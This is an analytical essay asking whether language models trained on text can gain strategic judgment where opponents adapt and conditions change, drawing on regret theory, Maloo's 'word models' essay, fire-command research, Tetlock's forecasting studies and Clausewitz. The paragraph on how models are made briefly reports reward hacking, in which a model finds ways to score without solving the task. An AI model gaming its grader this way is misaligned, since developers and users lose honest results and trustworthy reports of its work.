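# Can AI Models Trained on Text Acquire Judgment Where Opponents Adapt and Conditions Change?

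## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. A common doubt is whether this can give them good judgment. Good decisions in war, diplomacy, markets and negotiation seem to rest on something that people learn by acting and suffering the consequences of their mistakes, and it is not obvious that documents contain it. If they do not, a model could write an excellent memo about a crisis and still give poor advice during one. Resolving this doubt depends on old questions about skill and experience, and on newer ones about how these models work. The question matters in practice because a minister or trader who consults a model has to decide how much weight to give its answer.

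### Judgment, opponents and change

Judgment here means the ability to choose well when no rule settles the choice and the relevant facts are incomplete. A foreign minister who must answer an ultimatum tonight, with two contradictory intelligence reports and no treaty clause that fits, needs far more of it than a tax clerk who carefully applies a clear rule to a complete file. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, discusses the trade-off between rules and judgment. Sticking to rules makes behaviour predictable and hard to manipulate, but rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

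Judgment becomes strategic when the result depends on what other agents do. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models built on military wargames, defines strategic reasoning as the ability to assess how several agents behave in a changing environment and to form and adapt plans. This definition combines two sources of difficulty, opponents and changing conditions, which can occur separately.

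In an adversarial domain, other agents with opposed interests observe what you do and change their behaviour to beat it. Chess is adversarial because the opponent sees every move and looks for the most damaging reply. But the rules don't change, and a position that was lost against best play a century ago is still lost today, so old games remain good evidence.

In a non-stationary domain, the relation between situations, actions and results changes over time, so past data become misleading. A shop that sets prices faces this problem when its customers' tastes drift, even though no customer changes taste to beat the shop. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) mentions several problems of this sort, including choosing which products to stock and routing internet data when delays vary.

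In quantitative trading, opponents adapt and conditions change. Ankit Maloo, in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (2026), describes how a real pattern in the data stops holding because a trader uses it. The trader acts on a signal, others detect it, and the profit shrinks. Then somebody starts to trade ahead of him, and finally somebody fakes the signal to take his money.

### How a current model is made

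A text-trained model first gains its knowledge by predicting text, even if it later receives other kinds of training. Developers build current models in stages, and the openly documented Olmo 3 models show the usual order. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes pretraining, a further round of "midtraining", an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

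During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to hold a great deal of knowledge. Anthropic calls this knowledge "parametric memory" in its teaching material and describes the facts in it as a side effect of learning to predict text.

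"Text" is a little too narrow even as a description of the raw data. For Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, but no audio or video. The text includes software code, mathematical data, conversations from users who gave permission, and synthetic text from other models.

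After pretraining, the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers in supervised fine-tuning. In preference tuning, the developer supplies alternative answers to the same request, with a judgment of which is better, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the better one more likely. Some of these judgments come from people. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms to select preferred answers, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also has Claude rank possible responses using the constitution, and can train later versions on those rankings.

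In reinforcement learning on tasks, by contrast, the model has to act. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the model gets a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. It makes an attempt, which a grader, usually automatic, scores. The developer then uses the scored attempts to update the weights in favour of whatever worked. Typical tasks include repairing a bug in a code repository until the tests pass, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a holiday-rental site, and building a pivot table that matches a reference solution. The model learns from the differences between successful and failed attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't show what to do differently. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers therefore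 removed prompts that the model already solved too often.

So a current model has, in a plain sense, acted and been penalized for errors many times. But in these examples it has mostly not faced an opponent. A unit test does not adapt to the model to make its next attempt fail. The one exception is "reward hacking", a constant complaint among Barber and Denain's interviewees, but there the model is in the opponent's role. It finds a way to score without solving the task, the developers repair the grader, and the search for loopholes starts again.

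A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and only the input changes. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces an answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" distinct from the training data. Earlier turns of a conversation remain in the window in full until it fills up, and by early 2026 some models had room for a million tokens. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets a model write notes to files and consult them in later conversations. A model that has exchanged forty messages with a negotiator can therefore have the whole record available when it writes the next one, though it may not use it well.

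### Rock-paper-scissors and the price of a habit

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to make "the opponent adapts" precise. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If your opponent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, always playing paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. No other strategy does as well against this opponent. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.4.

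The opponent notices and moves to 60% scissors, with 20% each of rock and paper. Your paper habit now earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 a round, even though you are still playing exactly as you learned to from the old data. Someone who chose among the three throws with equal probability would have averaged 0 a round both before and after the change.

A fixed strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against a strategy that cannot be beaten on average. Against "always paper" the best opponent always plays scissors and gains 1 a round, so the exploitability is 1, the maximum in this game. Random play has an exploitability of 0. A strategy that profits from an opponent's pattern generally has a pattern of its own that others can exploit, but you can reduce that risk by accepting a smaller profit. If you play paper 60% of the time and the other throws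 20% each, you earn 0.16 a round against the original rock-lover, instead of the 0.4 you would earn by always playing paper, but you lose at most 0.4 a round on average instead of 1.

Regret instead measures how much more a player could have earned. Static regret compares the player's earnings with what the best single action, played in every round, would have earned. Dynamic regret compares them with what the best action in each separate round would have earned. In a 100-round match where the opponent changes after round 50, the best single action is rock, which earns nothing in the first half and 0.4 a round in the second, for a total of 20. Playing paper in the first half and rock in the second would have earned 40. The table gives averages for four ways of playing.

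| Way of playing | Earned over 100 rounds | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Always rock | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Paper for 60 rounds, then rock | 32 | −12 | 8 | 1 |

Adapting to an opponent and being hard to exploit are separate abilities. Always playing rock has zero static regret in this match but misses half of the possible winnings. Random play and always playing paper have the same regret, although random play cannot be exploited and always playing paper could lose every round. The player in the last row, who needs ten bad rounds to notice the change, does best by a wide margin but is still fully exploitable, because an opponent who knew the schedule could win every throw.

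The distinction between the two regrets matters because learners can limit static regret under almost any conditions. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, treat a repeated game as a learning problem in which the other players' choices determine the payoff of each of the learner's actions in each round. They call a method "no-regret" if its static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Known algorithms achieve this against any sequence of payoffs, including one chosen by an adversary.

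No strategy can guarantee the same for dynamic regret in every setting. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) add up the largest change in any action's payoff from each round to the next, and call the limit on this total a variation budget. If the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, some strategies have an average shortfall against the best action in each round that goes to zero, but no strategy can guarantee this if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the match above, the opponent's one switch adds 0.8 to the total, because the largest change is in the value of paper, which drops from 0.4 to −0.4. Ten bad rounds soon have little effect on the average if the opponent then settles down, but the average shortfall may never go to zero if the opponent keeps making an unpredictable switch of that size every 50 rounds.

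In their later paper on slot-machine problems, where the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, Besbes and colleagues show that with K actions, T rounds and a variation budget V, the worst-case dynamic regret of any strategy is at least a constant times (K·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). When nothing changes, good methods achieve regret of order √T. The difference is large over long periods. If V stays constant, going from a thousand rounds to a million cuts the minimum average regret per round about tenfold, compared with about thirtyfold at the √T rate.

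The proof shows why a cleverer learner does not escape the problem. It divides the match into blocks and, at the start of each block, randomly picks one action to be slightly better than the others. The advantage is so small that the block ends before any learner could reliably find the better action. Because each pick is random, observations from one block are no help in the next. A learner that keeps old observations relies on outdated information, but discarding them leaves it with too little to go on. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting.

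The result covers every strategy that chooses based on past actions and observations, with or without randomness, so it applies to a veteran general as well as a language model. But it is a result about the worst case. Someone who knows how this kind of opponent usually changes can do much better than the bound when the opponent changes in that way. Experience can therefore provide a good guess about how things will shift, though it cannot protect against shifts that no guess anticipates. The question is then whether models trained on text can learn to guess as well as an experienced person.

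### Maloo's case against "word models"

Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for AI agents, published his essay in the newsletter Latent Space in February 2026. He supports his argument with examples, not experiments, but he states the doubt about what models can learn from text more sharply than most people who raise it.

The argument starts from a disagreement between a trial lawyer, who finds it absurd that AI could replace her, and a startup founder who has never practised law and thinks it already has. When they read the same legal brief, the founder notices that it sounds like a brief, while the lawyer notices where the other side will attack it.

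His main illustration is smaller. Somebody three weeks into a new job needs an overworked designer, Priya, to review some mockups, and asks ChatGPT to draft the message. The draft is courteous and tells Priya there is no hurry. A friend in finance approves. A colleague with three years in the company tells the newcomer not to send it: Priya sorts requests by urgency, and this one announces that it has none. It also leaves open whether she is agreeing to ten minutes or two hours. The colleague proposes asking for fifteen minutes before Friday on one specific problem. In Maloo's account the friend judged the words, and the colleague ran a simulation of the person who would read them. (Priya is not an adversary, and the newsletter's editor objects in a footnote that cooperative and adversarial situations need the same kind of modelling.)

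He then divides work into chess-like and poker-like domains. In chess both players see the whole board, and a player can calculate the best move without a theory of the opponent's mind. In poker each player holds private cards, so the players have to reason about what the others know, what they want and what they believe about everyone else. Maloo counts programming, formal proof, translation and invoice matching as chess-like, and expects language models to do well there. Negotiation, litigation and trading are poker-like. He says many jobs mix the two. A software engineer's code has a checkable core, but the engineer also has to work out what a client really wants and how other developers will misuse the product. A task's difficulty doesn't determine its category, since proving theorems is hard but chess-like and haggling over a salary is easy but poker-like.

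The division is useful, but it blends two things, hidden information and an opponent who reacts. Maloo calls programming chess-like partly because nobody is trying to counter the model, but in chess an opponent plainly is. Chess lacks only the hidden information. A doctor with a puzzling patient has hidden information but no opponent, and it is unclear which category that case belongs in. For the question of judgment in war or markets, the combination is what matters.

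Maloo expects models to fail in poker-like domains because of how they are trained. Models, he writes, are "graded on artifacts, not on reactions". In preference tuning, a rater looks at an answer in isolation and rewards it for being helpful, polite and balanced. If the answer is an email, nobody sends it and waits to see whether the counterparty takes advantage of it. Human experts do learn from reactions, because opponents prepare replies to their predictable arguments and a concession that betrays weakness costs them money. The model learns what a reasonable person would write, which may be quite different from what holds up against somebody with opposed interests.

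He thinks reading more would not fix this, because "text is the residue of action". When an investor publishes a thesis, for example, the document omits how much the investor staked, how the timing avoided giving the plan away, and what the investor would do tomorrow if the thesis proved wrong. The wording may itself be strategic, chosen to avoid shifting the market against the investor. The skill lies in continually asking conditional questions (if I do this, what will they do, and what will they learn about me?), but the published text records only the resulting move.

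Maloo accepts that a user can help by telling the model to be aggressive and to expect counter-moves. But a model with a fixed instruction will follow it consistently, so a human counterparty can probe for the pattern and then exploit it by opening with an extreme demand, bluffing, or leaving terms vague and letting the model read them charitably. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to be enough either, because the model would first have to recognize that a politely worded exchange is a contest, and he thinks nothing in its training marks that difference. He proposes training on outcomes, in environments where other self-interested agents react, probe and adapt, and where being exploited counts as failure.

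Two parts of this argument need correcting. Maloo writes that a model cannot adapt to probing because it does not observe the probing as it happens. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the context window contains the other side's messages along with the model's replies. A model may well fail to draw the right conclusion from them, but that has to be tested by experiment. Maloo is also inconsistent about Pluribus, Meta's poker program. He first praises it for balancing its bets across all the hands it might hold, so that opponents can learn nothing useful from watching. Later he contrasts it with language models because it adjusts to being observed. Balanced play is more like the random row in the table. It needs no adjustment because opponents have no habit to find. Maloo complains both that language models are exploitable and that they do not adapt, but fixing one problem might not fix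 the other.

The essay is also inconsistent about how strong its conclusion is. Maloo writes of a "permanent handicap" but allows nearby that models could catch up by brute force, though very inefficiently.

### The argument in four premises

Without the examples, the argument needs four premises.

- *Dependence*: strategic judgment depends on knowledge gained by acting and being punished for errors.
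- *Non-transmission*: text does not carry that knowledge.
- *Ceiling*: a text-trained model can acquire only what text carries.
- *No Substitute*: nothing else in the model's training or use supplies the rest.

If all four hold, text-trained models lack strategic judgment. The argument is valid, and it needs every one of them.

The argument works only if acting and suffering the consequences is necessary for acquiring judgment, or at least far better than any alternative. Many good negotiators surely learned by losing, but it does not follow that there is no other way to learn what they know. A child can learn that a stove is hot by touching it or from a warning. Experience also teaches people well only under certain conditions, which crises may not meet.

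The non-transmission premise is Maloo's claim about residue, but his wording is milder than the premise requires. He writes that the skill is "not fully contained" in text and that documents reveal it weakly, which leaves room for text to carry part of it. If it does, the argument can show at most that models have less judgment than they would have with experience. Part of what the best negotiators know might still exceed what most people know when they negotiate. Much of the dispute depends on how much of the knowledge text carries, and neither side can settle that by pointing to a skill that is hard to describe.

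Ceiling is the premise most likely to be accepted without examination, because it can look like a truism. If it covered everything the model ever learns, it would rule out any contribution from reinforcement learning by definition, and No Substitute would be redundant. The fair reading limits it to what the model learns from its text. Even then, "what text carries" is ambiguous. It could mean what authors put into words, or whatever a sufficiently good learner could infer from the whole collection, including regularities that no author stated or noticed. For example, a large archive of negotiations that records each offer and the reply it drew contains information about how people react to offers, even if nobody in it theorizes about the subject. Ceiling is doubtful on the first meaning and close to trivial on the second. But the second meaning makes Non-transmission much harder to defend,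 because the whole archive has to lack the knowledge, not just each document in it.

No Substitute has to rule out the most: images, preference tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks, the record of the current encounter in the context window, and notes kept from earlier encounters. Maloo addresses preference tuning directly and prompting at some length. The essay covers reinforcement learning mainly in a footnote, where the editor says the method was still young and had not spread far beyond mathematics, code and the grading of documents. The examples in Barber and Denain's survey broadly fit that description. But this reflects what developers had chosen to build. The same loop of attempt, score and update would run if an opponent replaced the unit test, and Maloo's remedy is to make that replacement. He must therefore accept No Substitute as a description of the models he was writing about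 but reject it as a law.

He does name a serious practical obstacle. A developer cannot score a negotiating email until the negotiation ends, which may take months, and by then other parties will have influenced the result. Decisions in a war are even harder to score because nobody can rerun the war with a different opening. Using simulated opponents avoids the delay, but the model may learn only how to beat the simulation.

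Even if the argument succeeded in full, it would not show that people should refuse to defer to models. Deference means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it, without being persuaded by the reasons. Whether to defer depends partly on who would decide instead. The limit on dynamic regret applies to a cabinet as much as to a model, and an official whose experience comes from a different kind of crisis may also lack the relevant judgment. The case against deferring to models therefore also requires that somebody better is available and that people can tell who it is.

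Conversely, a model could have excellent judgment and still not merit deference, because nobody had good grounds to trust that judgment. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic ties trust in the judgment of a person or system to insight into their intentions and abilities, whether from direct checks, a track record or both. In a crisis without close precedent, no adviser, human or not, has much of a relevant track record. An official can still use a model without deferring to it by reading its analysis, testing the reasons and keeping what holds up, which requires less of the model and more of the official than deference does.

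## When experience produces good judgment

If the Dependence premise is right, strategic judgment requires acting and being punished for errors. Psychologists have studied experienced professionals for decades, and for a long time two groups of them held opposite views of expert judgment. One group watched firefighters, nurses and chess masters at work and was impressed by their judgment. The other compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple formulas and found that the professionals were seldom more accurate. Both groups were largely right about the people they studied, which raises the question of how the two kinds of work differ.

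### How fire commanders choose

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had served for 23 years on average. The US Army funded the work to learn how people decide under extreme time pressure. Each officer recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers identified 156 moments in these accounts when the officer could have acted differently. In more than 80% of these decisions, the officer recognized the type of situation and knew how to respond. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that he had compared options side by side. The researchers had expected officers to compare only two options at a time, and had thought even that a radical hypothesis.

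Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy roof, that match a pattern formed over many earlier fires. The pattern includes expectations about what should happen next and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response in this particular building. He acts if it works in his imagination, adjusts it if it nearly works, and otherwise moves on to the next most typical response, without ever listing the options and scoring them.

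One officer arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. The standard harness straps on from the front, but she was face down, and he could picture how turning her over might go wrong. A second kind of strap had the same drawback. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a thick coat, and she slid through it, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. Through recognition, he had quickly found an option that looked good enough, but he realized afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

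Experience can also help people notice when a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

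The researchers relied on the officers' memories and studied how they chose, without scoring whether they chose correctly, so the interviews cannot show that the veterans did better than a novice with a checklist would have. The one incident where the commanders lacked relevant experience is better evidence that experience mattered. An oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, with flames more than 50 feet high. The local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over options, achieved little in two days and took the third day off to plan. Consultants who had dealt with fires of that size saw immediately what to do. The chiefs' long experience had made them good at fighting their usual fires, but it didn't carry over to this one.

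### Regular cues and honest feedback

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, had reason to doubt his own as a young man in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, he felt just as sure of them. He later spent several years comparing views with Klein, and in 2009 they published their points of agreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. In it, they adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory.

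If so, skilled intuition requires two things. First, the environment must have stable, though possibly only statistical, relations between cues that somebody could in principle identify and what happens next. They call this high validity. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions, because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut.

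The conditions apply to tasks, so they can hold for part of a professional's job and not for the rest. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. They don't dwell on the reason, but one difference is that a fraudster is trying to make the accounts look normal.

Practice can also do harm. The psychologist Robin Hogarth's favourite example was a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands. Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading.

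*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) sharpens the distinction by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If the local university then lowers its standards and the manager doesn't notice, what he learned from earlier applicants no longer fits the new ones. Conditions that change over time usually make an environment wicked, but the paper makes an exception when the change itself can be learned, as with the seasons. Similarly, the mathematics of regret allows for better results than the worst case when the change can be learned.

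They also describe a trap in learning through punishment. Managers may try a new process, get a bad result immediately and never try it again. If the result was just bad luck, they will never find out, because they have stopped collecting evidence.

### Fires, cards, shares and wars

Applied to four kinds of decision, the two conditions give quite different results.

| Decision | Are the cues regular? | Is there enough practice with clear feedback? |
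|---|---|---|
| Fighting a fire | Mostly | Yes for common fires, no for rare ones |
| Playing poker | Yes, on average | Yes, over many hands |
| Picking stocks | Hardly | Results are plentiful but teach little |
| Deciding on war | Weakly | No |

Fire commanders get good feedback. When water hits the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, so an officer who has aimed at the wrong place soon finds out.

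A good poker bet often loses. Suppose an even-money bet wins 60% of the time. A fair coin tossed 100 times will usually land heads between 40 and 60 times, so a player needs around a hundred such bets before the record begins to look different from luck. A regular player can make that many. Some information stays hidden, since opponents who fold rarely show their cards, but Kahneman and Klein still count poker as a high-validity game. Skill is therefore possible even when opponents adapt. The deck and the rules stay the same however much the players change, and a player can learn a great deal about both.

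Stock pickers fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it. Maloo's trader lost his signal this way, as competitors exploited the same regularity until it disappeared. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Some stock pickers will succeed by chance and conclude that they are skilled. The industry's records make this mistake easier, because fund companies drop their worst funds, which makes past returns look better than they were.

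War is the hardest case to classify. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as an uncertain activity in which the best moves reliably improve the odds. That is plausible for an officer who has moved troops across country many times, but much less so for the decision to go to war, which a head of government may face once or twice. The results take years to arrive and depend on what the enemy decides, and a leader who backs down never learns whether the other side was bluffing. At one war a decade, the poker player's hundred trials would take a thousand years, and warfare would change during that time. Kahneman and Klein also treat long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, and a decision to go to war usually rests on such a forecast.

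### Experts and forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experience helps people predict politics. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*) and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question. For example, a government might lose strength, hold its position or gain strength at the next election, and growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock then measured the experts' calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated expert gives events a 10% chance, they happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities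 to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average. They barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome the same probability, and they lost to simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Neither years of experience nor working on the topic being forecast made a forecaster more accurate, and this finding counts most against Dependence.

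Knowledge still helped, since the experts did far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins complains that people rarely mention this result. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that the benefit of extra knowledge levels off at about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows, and that a doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing beyond that. If they are right, most of what helps people forecast politics is already in print.

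Thinking style did make a difference. Using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small ones and readily change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Some of the study's limits may have made the experts look worse than they are. They answered anonymously, with no reward for accuracy, and probably gave many questions little thought. Tetlock also chose hard questions and left out absurd answers, which helped the equal-probability strategy. People have taken the book as permission to ignore experts altogether, which Tetlock calls a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

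Later work showed that some people do forecast reliably better than others. From 2011 the research arm of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast things such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyse more than 150,000 of these forecasts, made by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. The organizers used Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and therefore a 25% chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

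Tetlock and Barbara Mellers belonged to the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Each year it put the top 2% of its forecasters together in elite teams. The scores of these "superforecasters" did not slip back towards the average the next year, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. The best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They spent longer on a question before answering, revised their forecasts more often, and treated forecasting as a skill to practise. It is hard to say how much these habits caused the accuracy, since keen and clever people may be more likely both to have the habits and to forecast well.

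The evidence is stronger for training and teamwork because the project randomly assigned people to them. Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from each at about 10%. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for wishful thinking. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35%.

The participants came from places such as professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and did not need to have governed or commanded anything. They did have practice and eventually feedback, so the result doesn't count against learning from errors. But their errors were in forecasts and had few consequences for them beyond a worse score. The tournament also tested only part of judgment. Forecasters had to estimate how likely a clash was, but they didn't have to act on it, as a minister would, or deal with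 the other side's reaction.

### Clausewitz and the officer who has never seen war

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who first saw combat at about thirteen, made the classic case for experience in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. He writes that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. He attributes the difficulty to friction, the countless small mishaps that no plan foresees and that together make an army fall short of its goal. In his examples, fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into eight hours, so a battalion arrives too late. He compares action in war to walking through water, where a natural movement becomes hard.

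Clausewitz argues that friction separates real war from war on paper. This is a better argument for experience than the usual appeal to the wisdom of veterans, because it identifies what a reader misses. Written orders contain the plan, and histories often leave out practical difficulties such as mud. A commander who has seen many marches go wrong knows how much time to allow and which subordinates to doubt when they report that they are on schedule. Such delays are frequent and visible, so officers have fairly good conditions for learning from them.

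Clausewitz's other argument is about *coup d'œil*, the commander's rapid grasp of a situation that others would understand only after long study, if at all. Klein and colleagues use his term for what their fire officers did. In their explanation, a good option comes to mind first because the commander has met the pattern before. Someone who has to reason everything out will often be too late when minutes matter.

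Yet officers cannot learn their trade mainly by fighting. Many serve a whole career without a major war, and those who command in one are usually doing so for the first time. So they study campaigns, walk over old battlefields and play war games. Clausewitz thought peacetime manoeuvres a feeble substitute for combat but still worth having, and he advised armies to bring in foreign officers who had seen recent fighting. He also wrote a great deal of military history, and he preferred recent wars as examples because weapons and conditions had changed too much for older ones to be a safe guide.

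First-hand experience can mislead in the same way. After Austria lost a war to France in 1859, its generals trained their infantry to copy the French bayonet charges. Seven years later, Prussian troops with breech-loading rifles inflicted devastating losses on the attacking Austrian columns. Prussia had not fought a great power since 1815, and its staff officers had prepared with war games and the study of past campaigns. Rifles and railways explain much of Prussia's victory, so the war doesn't prove that study beats experience.

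Learning from other people's experience also works across professions. A retired New York deputy fire chief cited in Fire Engineering's *Fireground Command Decisions* says the US Marine Corps routinely uses the experiences of the city's fire commanders to teach life-and-death decisions. Diplomats depend even more on written records, because they can't rehearse a peace conference with the real participants. They read their predecessors' cables and histories of earlier negotiations. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when no leader had been through a nuclear confrontation of that kind, President Kennedy had in mind Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe stumbled into war in 1914, though it is impossible to say how much it helped him.

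A defender of Dependence could fairly reply that officers who read about a failed attack have already led tired people and misjudged a deadline, and that they use those memories to make sense of what they read. Reading history may therefore extend experience but be unable to replace it. These examples can't settle whether a text-trained model has anything that could serve the same purpose as those memories.

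War games are a harder case for the premise. An officer in a war game acts against an opponent and is punished for errors, though nobody dies. If this doesn't count as the relevant experience, then armies put a great deal of effort into training that should do little for judgment. If it does, Dependence doesn't require real wars or real losses, and a model trained against simulated opponents could in principle meet it.

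### How much of Dependence survives

Dependence is too strong in its strict form, which holds that judgment requires errors and punishment in the domain itself. It holds up best for quick decisions in regular settings, such as a burning house or a poker table. People usually acquire skill in these settings through practice, which may be the only way for them to become fast enough. Even there, much of the learning can be second-hand. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about specific cases, identified the cues they were using and built a training programme for new nurses around those cues.

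The premise that experience produces good judgment is weakest for rare, large decisions such as going to war, because people make few of them and get poor feedback. A veteran statesman may well have better judgment than a newcomer, particularly about people he has dealt with for years, but Tetlock's results give no reason to assume this just because he has served longer.

This also lowers the standard models have to meet. Maloo compares models with experts who have learned from opponents' reactions, and such experts exist in law courts and trading firms. But on the long-range political questions that Tetlock tested, the typical expert hardly does better than assigning equal odds to every outcome, and even the best forecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions with deadlines months away. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that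 compared expert judgment with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the gap to consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same case and people often don't.

Formulas, though, need many similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. A crisis without close precedent has neither, so the track record of formulas doesn't show that a model would do well in one. That record does mean that a model and the people it would advise should be tested the same way, by scoring their forecasts against what happened, because a long career in a field with little feedback is weak evidence of judgment.

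## Tacit knowledge and what text leaves out

Philosophers call knowledge tacit when a person can act on it but cannot fully state it. For example, intensive care nurses who spotted infections in newborns before blood tests did could not at first explain how they knew. If strategic judgment is mostly tacit, it may never be written down, and a model could not learn it from text. This is the usual argument for Non-transmission, the premise that text does not carry the knowledge that judgment depends on.

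### Faces, bicycles and rules

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought that they use facial features as clues while attending to the whole face, and that focusing on the clues tends to disrupt the performance, as when a pianist starts watching her fingers. In an earlier book, he had worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given lean, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorizing it isn't enough to keep someone from falling off.

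Polanyi also considered a possible counterexample. Police had begun to give witnesses collections of pictured noses, mouths and other features, and with these a witness could tell what he knew by assembling a reasonable likeness of a suspect. Polanyi replied that the witness had still known more than he could tell beforehand, and that he could not say how he matched his memory to the pictures. Both replies are fair, but in making them Polanyi accepted that people may be able to convey knowledge they can't put into words in some other way. Anyone who claims that text can't transmit tacit knowledge has to rule this out, and can't do so just by repeating that we know more than we can tell.

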